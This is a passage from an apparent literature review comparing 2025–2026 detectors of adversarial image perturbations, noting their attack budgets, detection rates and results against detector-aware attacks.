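Detector papers from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in what they allow the attacker to know. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) protects CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Its detector caught 99.97 per cent of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 natural images. At that false alarm rate, a digit detector would flag only about 0.2 per cent of unaltered eight-digit numbers. But the attacks used to measure the detection rate were all limited to an L∞ distortion of 3/255 and targeted only the classifier, so they do not show how much more distortion an attacker who knows about the detector would need.

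Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, relative to the overall brightness of the image. On one photograph of peppers, at an L∞ budget of 16/255, the fast gradient sign method raised this measure to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its normal value, and projected gradient descent raised it to about twice normal. A smooth wave of the same maximum size changed it by only about 1 per cent, so the detector responds to the shape of a change rather than its size. Corbino concedes that an attacker who took the measure into account could bring it close to normal, but would succeed less often or need a larger budget. A defender would need to know how much larger, but the experiment does not include such an attack.

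In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study how to keep a detector when the classifier behind it is replaced. One of their three datasets consists of photographed house numbers, which are closer to a real digit-reading task than MNIST. They use four detector-aware attacks, each of which tries to increase the classifier's error while making the detector less likely to flag the image. All four attacks use a single L∞ budget of 8/255, so the results can't show how much more distortion an attacker would need on the images where the attacks fail.

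Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, detect adversarial examples by looking for sudden changes between a network's layers. Their most direct attack on CIFAR-10 combined the classifier's loss with the detector's score. At a distortion of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the system withstood this attack on only 21 to 23 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly. The attack worked best with the largest of the three weights they tried for the detector's score, so a larger weight might have worked even better.

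With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood the same attack on more than 93 per cent of such images. Like the result of Zhao and colleagues, this suggests that a detector is most useful when the classifier is hard to fool. A second attack by someone else would also be worthwhile, since by Tramèr's argument very robust detection at 8/255 implies a very robust classifier at 4/255.

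Yun and colleagues also used an attack that tries to improve its result against the classifier without undoing progress against the detector, or the reverse. They ran it at two budgets and compared their detector with an earlier one called BEYOND, again at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Detector | Images withstood, L∞ 0.01 | Images withstood, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% |
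| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |

The earlier detector is better at the smaller budget and worse at the larger one, which is about three times as big. Testing at only one of these budgets would have made one detector look clearly better. Two budgets are also too few to show how evasion varies with distortion, so a defender who expects changes of around 0.02 could not tell from these results which detector to choose.
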